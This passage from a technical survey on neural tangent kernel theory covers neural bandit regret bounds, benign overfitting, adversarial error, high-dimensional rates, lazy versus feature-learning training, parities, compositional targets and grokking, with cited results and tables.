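The information gain also affects bandit problems. In each of T rounds, an algorithm chooses an input, such as an article to recommend, and learns from the noisy reward it receives. Its regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best input. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round goes to zero.

A standard strategy is to choose the input with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), the predicted reward plus a multiple of its uncertainty. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019) applied this to neural networks in an algorithm called NeuralUCB, with a regret bound of order γ√T, where γ is the effective dimension of the tangent kernel. The bound looks like √T if one treats γ as a constant. With Vakili and colleagues' estimate of γ, it grows like T to the power

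1/2 + d/(2ν+d).

For ReLU, the exponent of T in the regret bound is at least 1 in every dimension, and on S² it is 7/6. This makes the bound vacuous when rewards are between 0 and 1, because regret over T rounds then never exceeds T. For CELU on S², the exponent is 9/10, but in general it is below 1 only if the activation's smoothness s exceeds (d+1)/2. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) also shows that NeuralUCB's regret bound grows at least linearly in T in the worst case. The algorithm's actual regret may be much smaller.

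Kassraie and Krause repaired the bound for ReLU with SupNeuralUCB, a more complicated algorithm whose regret is of order √(γT). Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, extended this to powers of ReLU. The exponent becomes

(ν+d)/(2ν+d),

which on S² is 5/6 for ReLU and 7/10 for squared ReLU. No algorithm can beat this exponent for Matérn kernels. Algorithms of the "Sup" type explore too much in practice, so Salgia and colleagues designed one that also uses lower confidence bounds. It outperformed NeuralUCB and SupNeuralUCB in their experiments.

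For ordinary kernel regression, *Open Problem* (2021) asked whether the simple UCB strategy is actually worse or its analysis is too loose. In *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) showed that a ridge penalty that grows with T guarantees sublinear regret, with exponent (ν+2d)/(2ν+2d). Their proof assumes ν > 1/2 and bounded eigenfunctions. It does not directly apply to the ReLU tangent kernel, which has ν = 1/2 and whose eigenfunctions, the spherical harmonics, are unbounded for d ≥ 2.

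Part of the remaining gap to the optimal exponent comes from the algorithm and its tuning rather than from loose analysis. Wang and Zhang (2023), in *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism*, proved that simple UCB cannot achieve the optimal rate for Matérn kernels if the product of the ridge penalty and the exploration coefficient grows like a power of T. They built targets with a single bump and showed that the algorithm spends too many rounds ruling out bumps elsewhere. With the tuning of Whitehouse and colleagues, Wang and Zhang's lower bound has the exponent (ν+2d)/(2ν+2d), the same as the upper bound's, so only different tuning or a different algorithm can do better.

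Algorithms that rely directly on the smoothness of the target avoid the restriction on ν. Their regret bounds hold for Matérn kernels with every ν > 0, according to *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025). *Near-Optimal Regret in Adversarial Kernel Bandits* (May 2026) reached the exponent (ν+d)/(2ν+d) even when an adversary chooses the reward functions. *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) instead assumes that the reward belongs to a class of ReLU networks, which is much smaller than the kernel's function space. Estimating the network directly, without the tangent kernel, gives regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

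### Training to zero error on noisy labels

Early stopping leaves some training error, but people often train networks until they fit every label. If the labels are noisy, the network fits the noise too. The overfitting is benign if the error at new inputs still goes to zero as the dataset grows.

On the circle, ridgeless regression with the Laplace kernel and dense data fits a function that is almost a straight line between neighbouring points. If the noise at two neighbours is ε_1 and ε_2, the error at a fraction u of the way between them is (1 − u)ε_1 + uε_2. Its variance is σ²[(1 − u)² + u²], which averages 2σ²/3 over the gap. More data shorten the gaps but do not change this average, so overfitting is not benign.

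Haas and colleagues proved that this failure is general in any fixed dimension. For a rotation-invariant kernel on S^d with function space H^q, the expected excess error stays above a constant times σ² if training lasts longer than a fixed multiple of n^(2q/d) and the ridge penalty is zero or very small. The threshold arises because the effective dimension N(1/t) grows like t^(d/(2q)) and reaches n at this time. For ReLU on S², harmful overfitting begins at a time of order n^(3/2), while the best stopping time for a target in H^(3/2) is n^(3/5).

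Another of their theorems is not limited to gradient flow, but it holds for a narrower range of q. It applies to any function whose training error is below σ² by a fixed fraction and whose norm is at most a constant times that of the ridgeless fit. Such a function must fit the noise at a fixed fraction of the n examples. Its limited norm prevents it from returning to the target abruptly, so each of these examples causes error in a surrounding region of volume about 1/n. Together these regions make up a fixed fraction of the input space.

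The solution is to let the function return to the target faster. Haas and colleagues add a very narrow spike of height ρ to a smooth kernel k̃. If the spike is narrower than the smallest distance between two training inputs, it affects almost only the diagonal of the kernel matrix, which becomes K̃ + ρI. At a new input the spike contributes almost nothing, so ridgeless regression predicts

k̃(x, X)(K̃ + ρI)^(−1) y,

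which is the formula for ridge regression with the smooth kernel. The fit passes through every label, but away from the training inputs it behaves like a regularised fit. For a suitable ρ it reaches the optimal rate up to a factor of log² n. The function space can be the same as before, so kernels with equivalent spaces can differ in whether their ridgeless fits converge to the target at all.

Haas and colleagues produce the spike in a network by adding a sine wave to ReLU. They trained networks with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points on the circle. The added wave had height 0.014 and frequency 100. The plain ReLU network overfitted harmfully, while the modified network fitted all the labels with nearly the lowest possible test error. Removing the wave from the trained network left a smooth curve close to the target. The experiment was very small, and Haas and colleagues do not know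 how to design such activations for more complex networks and data.

### Adversarial inputs

Benign overfitting concerns average inputs and does not protect against an adversary who can move an input slightly. Hou and colleagues define the adversarial error as the largest squared difference between the prediction at any point within distance ε of x and the true value at x, averaged over x. For targets in H^r with p input coordinates, they prove that the optimal rate is

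ε^(2 min(1, r)) + n^(−2r/(2r+p)).

For r ≥ 1, the first term is ε², because moving the input by ε typically changes a smooth target by about ε. When r > p/2, a wide ReLU network reaches this rate with the same stopping time used for ordinary prediction, so it needs no adversarial training.

An interpolating network does much worse. With 10,000 examples spread evenly over a square of side 1, a disc of radius 0.05 contains about 80 training inputs. The largest noise among them is usually more than twice the standard deviation σ. An adversary can move x onto that input, where the network reproduces the noise exactly, so the squared error is then above 4σ². In general, the adversarial error grows at least like log(nε^p), so more data make it worse for a fixed ε. The spiky kernel of Haas and colleagues has the same weakness, although its average error goes to zero.

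To find out when this happens in training, Hou and colleagues proved that the smallest eigenvalue of the ReLU kernel matrix is proportional to the smallest distance between two inputs. This confirms the rough estimate for ReLU in the discussion of training speed. The smallest distance among n random inputs is about n^(−2/p), so fitting the slowest component takes time of about n^(1+2/p). Their theorem guarantees a large adversarial error after the longer time n^(1+6/p).

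They also computed the exact kernel predictions during training for synthetic data with one and five input coordinates and for diabetes data with ten. In each case, the adversarial error fell and then rose. With one coordinate it rose sharply, while in the other cases it levelled off at a high value. Averaging predictions over randomly shifted inputs, after discarding extreme values, kept the error stable with one coordinate but worked poorly on the other data.

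### High-dimensional inputs

All these rates hold for a fixed dimension as the number of examples grows. For 28-by-28 images on S^783, the ReLU tangent kernel's space is H^392, so a target needs 392 square-integrable derivatives to belong to it. The rate for such targets is about n^(−1/2), which is fast only because the assumption is so strong. For a target with two such derivatives, the optimal rate is n^(−4/787), and halving the error requires about 10^59 times as many examples.

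The same problem appears at realistic sample sizes. The sphere S^783 has 784 harmonics of degree 1, about 308,000 of degree 2 and 81 million of degree 3, so the 60,000 training images of MNIST are too few to determine even a general quadratic function. The fixed-dimension rates describe what happens when more data reveal higher and higher frequencies, and a dataset of this size is too small to reach that stage.

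High dimension can also make overfitting less harmful. The two-layer ReLU tangent kernel without biases has the expansion

Θ(u) = 1/π + u + 3u²/(2π) + …,

where the remaining terms add up to about 0.2 at u = 1. Two random points on S^783 typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/28 in size, which makes those terms negligible for different inputs. The kernel matrix is then almost that of a quadratic kernel plus 0.2 times the identity. The kernel's high-degree terms act like the spike of Haas and colleagues, and ridgeless regression behaves like ridge regression with quadratic functions. This is consistent with earlier results, which Haas and colleagues cite, that interpolation can be benign when the dimension grows with the number of examples. Real images are not random points on the sphere, however, and many pairs are far more similar than this.

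The fixed-dimension rates are more informative about image data if the images lie close to a smooth surface of much lower dimension. On a ten-dimensional surface, the ReLU kernel's space is H^(5.5) instead of H^392. The optimal rate for a target with two derivatives is then n^(−2/7), so halving the error takes about 11 times as many examples.

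## What a fixed kernel cannot explain, 2019 to 2026

A kernel predicts better when the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface. It gains much less when the inputs fill a high-dimensional space and only the target is simple, for example because it depends on three of 100 directions. Ordinary training can turn a network's neurons towards the directions the target depends on, whereas the neurons in a lazy network keep their random initial directions.

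### Ordinary and lazy training compared

Chizat and colleagues tested this by training a "student" network with 50 hidden neurons on 1,000 inputs from the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, labelled by a "teacher" network with three hidden ReLU neurons. They used the paired initialisation and varied the size of the student's initial weights, since larger weights make training lazier. The test error rose with the size of these weights and levelled off at the error of the linearised model. They also recorded the lowest test error during each run, to check that the lazy students' higher error was not due to training for too long. In a two-dimensional version with 15 examples, the neurons of an ordinary student moved to the teacher's directions, while those of a lazy student fitted the same data almost without moving.

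Widening the student made its predictions worse when its output was scaled by 1/√m, which leads to lazy training. With a scaling of 1/m, the test error stayed close to zero.

They then trained two standard convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Multiplying the output of VGG-11 by factors of up to 10 million made training lazier, and accuracy fell until it reached a plateau. Widening the networks seven- or eightfold barely helped the lazy versions.

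| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 99.4 | 91.0 |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| Fixed random features, from earlier work | not given | 84.2 |

The gap of about 30 points overstates what a fixed kernel loses. The lazy networks did not even fit their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned linear model, in which some components of the error shrink extremely slowly. They cite a linearised network that reached 77.4 per cent with a design that avoids this problem. The best fixed features in the table came within 7 points of the ordinary ResNet.

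A gap at one sample size might also close with more data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared how fast the test error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. The task was to tell dogs from horses in artificial images resembling CIFAR-10. The error fell as n^(−0.307) for a convolutional network, n^(−0.213) for its infinite-width NTK and n^(−0.185) for its empirical NTK at initialisation. Halving the error takes about 10 times as many examples for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width NTK and 42 times for the empirical one.

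The network's exponent was 0.276 at a quarter of the original width and 0.279 at 16 times that width. A learning rate ten times lower gave 0.262, closer to the kernel's exponent but still above it. Vyas and colleagues don't claim that the same gap appears on every dataset.

All three models used the scaling under which they coincide at infinite width, so a wide enough network must end up with the kernel's accuracy. With 4,000 training images, the network's accuracy first improved with width and then fell back towards the kernel's. Vyas and colleagues were able to train much wider networks on a second task, telling odd from even house numbers, and the decline was stronger there. They note that the kernel limit applies when the width is much larger than the number of examples, and that most networks in practice are much narrower.

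Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, looked for practical benefits that the kernel limit predicts: faster optimisation, reliable uncertainty estimates and better learning of several tasks in sequence. They found that wide versions of practical architectures did not behave as the theory predicts, although wide synthetic networks can show these benefits.

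### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, rely on attention, which combines information from different inputs according to their similarity. In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) studied a simplified form of attention without trained weights. It replaces the n-row matrix X of training inputs with XXᵀX, so each example becomes a mixture of all the examples, weighted by similarity. After rescaling, the mixtures enter a two-layer ReLU network. They measured how far the trained network's predictions were from those of its infinite-width kernel.

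| Model and data | Width 16 | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU, MNIST | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| With attention, MNIST | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| Plain ReLU, CIFAR-10 | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| With attention, CIFAR-10 | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

The plain network approached its kernel as it grew wider, while the network with attention was farther from its kernel at width 4,096 than at width 16. Minoza and colleagues explain this through the similarity matrix XXᵀ. Attention cubes this matrix and therefore its condition number, which rises from about 1,200 to 1.7 billion for MNIST. From this they derive a required width of more than 10^24 neurons for MNIST and 10^29 for CIFAR-10.

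The measurements are stronger evidence than these thresholds. The main argument relies on an upper bound on how far a finite network's kernel can be from its limit. Such a bound can show that a certain width is enough, but not that a smaller width fails. The argument also covers only the kernel at initialisation. The attention step has no trained weights, so it is fixed preprocessing, and the usual convergence results still apply to the ReLU network at some width. On CIFAR-10, the network with attention was closer to its kernel than the plain network at every width in the table.

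With the softmax function that real transformers use, the measured distance was almost zero, but only because attention had made all the inputs nearly identical. The experiments show that simplified attention does not approach its kernel at widths up to 4,096, but they do not establish what happens in a full transformer.

### A target with two informative coordinates

Experiments can't rule out that a better-tuned kernel would match a neural network. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Regularization Matters* that for one simple classification problem, the NTK needs many more examples than a network with a penalty on its weights.

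Each input has p coordinates. If the label is +1, the first two are (1, 0) or (−1, 0). If the label is −1, they are (0, 1) or (0, −1). All four cases are equally likely. The remaining p − 2 coordinates are random signs with no connection to the label. Four ReLU neurons without biases compute the label exactly:

y = max(0, x_1) + max(0, −x_1) − max(0, x_2) − max(0, −x_2).

Every input has length √(p − 1), so the NTK depends only on the inner product x·x' of two inputs. The random coordinates contribute N, a sum of p − 2 random signs, to this product. The first two coordinates contribute +1 or −1 if the labels agree and 0 if they differ. Since +1 and −1 are equally likely, the inner product averages zero in both cases. The linear part of the kernel therefore contains no information about the label.

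The quadratic part does contain some information about the label. On average, (x·x')² is p − 1 when the labels agree and p − 2 when they differ. But N² varies by about √2 p from one example to the next, so detecting a difference of 1 takes many examples. Summing y_i(x·x_i)² over n training examples gives a signal of n/2 and noise of about √(2n) p. The signal exceeds the noise only when n is above 8p², which is 80,000 for 100 coordinates.

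This calculation uses one simple predictor, but Wei and colleagues prove that the obstacle applies to every weighted sum of NTK functions centred at the training inputs. With up to p² examples, any such predictor misclassifies at least a constant fraction of new inputs, even at infinite width.

For the network, they consider the weights that minimise the logistic loss plus a small multiple of the sum of squared weights. The four-neuron solution has a sum of squares of 8, whatever p is. Networks with small weights that separate the training examples clearly also predict well, and the error bound in this case is of order

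√(p/n).

A number of examples proportional to p is therefore enough for any fixed error rate, whereas the kernel needs a number proportional to p².

The penalty is essential to the comparison because it pulls the weights towards zero and away from their initial values. The penalty of Plenk and colleagues instead pulls the weights back to their initial values, which keeps training lazy. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best weights. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent finds them in a polynomial number of steps for infinitely wide two-layer networks, but the proof requires differentiable neurons, so it does not directly cover ReLU.

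### Why rotation invariance is costly

A short argument shows that the difficulty goes beyond this example. Suppose the inputs cover the unit sphere in p dimensions evenly. Whatever the labels, a kernel prediction is a weighted sum of the n functions k(·, x_i). If there are N_l harmonics of degree l, these n functions can span at most n of the N_l independent directions. Neither the kernel nor the inputs favour any direction, so on average the fit can capture at most a fraction

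n/N_l

of the mean square of any target of degree l, even without noise. The target x_1² − x_2² depends on two coordinates, but for this kernel it is as hard as any other quadratic target.

With 100 coordinates there are 5,049 harmonics of degree 2, so 1,000 examples can capture at most 20 per cent of x_1² − x_2². A kernel that gave extra weight to x_1 and x_2 would do much better, but choosing it would require knowing in advance which coordinates matter.

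The same count applies to a single ReLU neuron. Its constant, linear and quadratic parts make up about 97.7 per cent of its mean square, and most of the rest is of degree 4 or higher. There are about 4.4 million harmonics of degree 4 in 100 dimensions. A kernel can therefore fit all but about 2 per cent of the neuron's mean square with a moderate number of examples, but needs millions to get much closer. According to earlier work cited in *A Gap Between the Gaussian RKHS and Neural Networks* (Kumar, Parhi and Belkin, 2025), a network can learn such a target from roughly p log p examples.

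Yehudai and Shamir proved a related limit on width. As Wei and colleagues summarise it, the number of random ReLU features needed to fit a single ReLU neuron in squared error grows exponentially with p. This limit applies to networks whose random features are not trained, while Wei and colleagues' limit is on the number of examples.

Parities show the gap most clearly. The inputs are vectors of p random signs, and the target is the product of k of them. A rotation-invariant kernel treats all products of k coordinates alike, so it has to distinguish between all of them. In *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) compared the NTK with an ordinary two-layer ReLU network of 512 neurons. An error of 1 is no better than always predicting zero.

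| Coordinates p | Factors k | Possible products | Examples | NTK error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 27,405 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 19,600 | 5,000 | 1.02 | 0.0056 |
| 50 | 4 | 230,300 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

The kernel's error is clearly below 1 only where the examples outnumber the possible products. The network has learned most of the target in every row.

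All these results assume a particular distribution of inputs, which leaves room for the reply that real data might be kinder to fixed features. In October 2026, Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved a separation that holds for every distribution. The inputs consist of b blocks of b² bits. Each block has a hidden list of required bit values, and the label is +1 if at least one block satisfies its whole list. A two-layer ReLU network learns every such rule in time of order

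exp(b^(2/3) × logarithmic factors),

while any fixed set of features that can represent all the rules must contain at least 2^(cb) features, for some constant c > 0.

The result answers an open question posed earlier in 2026. The architecture gives the network some help, since each neuron takes only one block as input. The training procedure is also unusual, with one noisy step for the hidden layer followed by ordinary training of the output layer. The lower bound is on the number of features, so it does not directly give the number of examples that a kernel with infinitely many features would need.

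### Targets built by composition

In these examples the kernel struggles because the input has many dimensions. Ganguli and Constantinescu looked for a gap on the circle, where dimension plays no part. Their target class contains the functions

f = f_D ∘ … ∘ f_1,

where each stage f_i is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of at most w neurons. The cost of a stage is the sum of |outgoing weight| × |incoming weight| over its neurons, plus |f_i(0)| and |f_i(1) − f_i(0)|. The costs of all D stages must add up to at most R, and |f| may not exceed R anywhere.

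They show that when the noise variance is proportional to R², the best possible squared error over this class lies between Dw²R²/n and D²w²R²/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The number of examples needed to reach a given error therefore grows only polynomially with D.

A sawtooth wave belongs to this class. As z goes from 0 to 1, the two-neuron network 2max(0, z) − 4max(0, z − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Its cost is 6. Composing D copies of it produces 2^(D−1) peaks at a total cost of at most 6D. The RKHS norm on the circle measures the square of the slope, which grows like 4^D. A deep network can thus represent, at low cost, a function whose RKHS norm is extremely large. Adding layers to the kernel does not help, since its function space is the same at every fixed depth.

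Ganguli and Constantinescu conclude that the NTK needs on the order of 4^D examples, while the best method needs at most about D⁴. They get 4^D by applying to the sawtooth a bound for the hardest function with a given RKHS norm. The bias and variance estimate for kernel regression suggests only on the order of 2^D, because fitting a frequency F on the circle also means fitting the noise at about F lower frequencies. This is still exponential, but ignoring constants, it overtakes D⁴ only beyond 16 stages.

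Real networks did no better than the kernel on the sawtooth target. For D above about 5, no training run beat a constant prediction, despite changes in depth, width, activation and optimiser. The sawtooth therefore shows a gap between the kernel and the best possible method, but not between the kernel and a trained network.

Smooth targets showed no such gap. On cosines with up to five half-waves, both methods improved steadily with more data. With 5,000 examples the NTK reached errors of about 10^(−11), compared with 10^(−7) for a network of width 2,048.

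### Infinite width with moving neurons

With the output factor 1/m, the neurons of a two-layer network keep moving however wide it becomes, provided that the learning rate grows in proportion to m. The rate at which the outputs change then depends on m times the tangent kernel, which is

(1/m) Σ_j [φ(w_j·x)φ(w_j·x') + v_j² φ'(w_j·x)φ'(w_j·x') x·x'].

The kernel is an average over neurons, so at infinite width it is no longer random. But the average uses the neurons' current parameters, so the kernel changes during training. The equation for kernel gradient descent still holds with this changing kernel.

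Yang and Hu extended this idea to deep networks. Their maximal update parametrisation sets the initial scale and learning rate of each layer so that the layer's features keep changing however wide the network becomes. Vyas and colleagues used the other scaling to study the feature learning that comes from finite width. The loss of accuracy in their widest networks therefore results from that scaling, not from width in general.

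### The function space of networks with small weights

Networks with moving neurons also have a function space, but its norm does not come from an inner product. Such a space is a Banach space rather than an RKHS. For a network with one hidden layer, the squared weights of one neuron add up to v² + ‖w‖², which is at least 2|v|‖w‖. The two are equal when |v| = ‖w‖, and a ReLU network can always balance its weights in this way without changing its output. Penalising the squared weights therefore has the same effect as penalising

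Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j‖.

The Banach space contains the functions for which this sum stays bounded as the number of neurons grows, up to an added linear function.

To compare it with a kernel, fix m random neurons with weight vectors w_j of length 1 and write f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_j φ(w_j·x). If only the output layer trains, the squared RKHS norm is at most Σ a_j². The average of all m neurons has a_j = 1/√m, so its squared norm is at most 1. The first neuron alone requires a_1 = √m, which makes Σ a_j² equal to m. Both functions have a Banach norm, (1/√m) Σ |a_j|, of 1. Using few neurons makes the RKHS norm large but not the Banach norm, so functions that vary in only a few directions have a much larger norm for the kernel than for the network.

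According to Kumar and colleagues, the Banach space strictly contains the RKHS of the Gaussian kernel on a bounded region. The RKHS of the ReLU tangent kernel contains rougher functions, and how it compares with the Banach space depends on the input dimension. In one dimension, it is H^1, which is larger than the Banach space because it requires only a square-integrable slope. In two or more dimensions, a single ReLU neuron belongs to the Banach space but not to the tangent kernel's RKHS.

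Kumar and colleagues show that the comparison with the Gaussian kernel changes on all of Euclidean space, where some functions have a finite RKHS norm but an infinite Banach norm for a network with one hidden layer. One example is a sum of Gaussian bumps of height 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, centered at points far apart. Its squared RKHS norm is close to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite, while its Banach norm behaves like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The proof covers odd dimensions.

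### Small datasets and fine-tuning

Fixed kernels have done well when data are scarce. In earlier work cited in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks* (Kim, Lozano and Yang, 2020), the NTK beat both its corresponding network and random forests in tests with few examples. In Geifman and colleagues' comparison on 90 small datasets, it also had a slightly higher average accuracy than a finite network. One likely reason is that a small dataset contains too little information to identify useful directions, so a network gains less from moving its neurons.

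Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a network on new data, may also be close to kernel regression. Under Chizat and colleagues' scale criterion, training is lazy when the initial error is small enough, and a network that has already learned a similar task may start near the right outputs. The kernel is then the empirical NTK at the pretrained weights, so its features come from data instead of random numbers.

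Vyas and colleagues measured how much a network's tangent kernel gains from earlier training. They trained networks on 1,000 to 1,024,000 images, then used each trained network's kernel to fit 500 images. The kernels kept improving as the first training set grew. But when the first set was fixed and the second grew, the kernel's error fell more slowly than an ordinary network's. Both stages used the same task, so this is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning for a new task. If the new task needs large changes in the output, the criterion gives no reason to expect lazy training.

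### Kernels that align with the task

The tangent kernel also helps describe networks that are not lazy, if one measures it throughout training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* explains that when the initial kernel suits the task poorly, a kernel that adapts to the target can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. In experiments by Vyas and colleagues, the empirical NTK kept improving at a steady rate through most of training, whereas earlier studies had found that it changes quickly at first and then settles.

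In grokking, an extreme case of late change, a network fits its training data early but predicts new examples badly for thousands more steps before its test accuracy rises sharply. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, September 2026) explains the delay through the interaction of the tangent kernel with weight decay, a penalty ½β‖θ‖² on the weights.

Take a two-layer ReLU network without biases. Doubling all its weights multiplies the output by four, so weight decay makes every output shrink at the rate 2β. Training pushes the output f towards the target y at a rate Λ(y − f), where Λ is the kernel's eigenvalue for that component. The two effects balance at

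f = yΛ/(Λ + 2β).

With β = 0.01, a component with Λ = 1 reaches 98 per cent of its target, while one with Λ = 0.02 reaches only 50 per cent. The predicted labels may already be correct on the training data, but an error remains, and it is largest in the components that the current kernel represents poorly.

In a finite network this error goes on changing the weights, and with them the kernel. Pracher and colleagues approximate the growth of one component by

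dΛ/dt = a(y − f) − 2βΛ,

where a is a positive number. As Λ grows, the network's output on that component grows too, until predictions for new examples cross the boundary to the correct label. The delay is proportional to 1/(ηβ), where η is the learning rate, so halving the weight decay doubles it. If the weight decay is too strong, Λ never grows enough for the network to predict new examples correctly.

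They tested this on addition modulo a prime. Between steps 3,000 and 20,000, the kernel for sums modulo 97 developed periodic patterns that match the structure of the task. Training accuracy had reached its maximum well before step 20,000. For sums modulo 23, they trained networks on an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays, and the delay scaled as 1/(ηβ), as predicted. A small transformer showed the same scaling, although the derivation does not cover it.

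The timing alone does not prove that feature learning causes grokking. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models with fixed features can also grok, with the same dependence on ηβ. The direct evidence is the observed change in the kernel. Their theory follows only one component at a time and assumes that a is positive. They fitted the predicted boundaries between successful and unsuccessful runs to the experiments.

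The kernel at the end of training can also enter an error bound. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, studied networks at a local minimum of the squared error plus a penalty ½λ‖θ‖². When the remaining errors add little curvature to the loss, the network's effective dimension is approximately

Σ_j [μ_j/(μ_j + λ)]²,

the same sum that gives the variance of kernel ridge regression. Here the μ_j are the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel matrix, divided by n, at the trained weights instead of the initial ones. The gap between training error and expected error is then of order √(effective dimension/n), provided that the predictions respond smoothly to small changes in the labels. The bound covers new noisy labels at the training inputs, so predictions at new inputs would need further assumptions.
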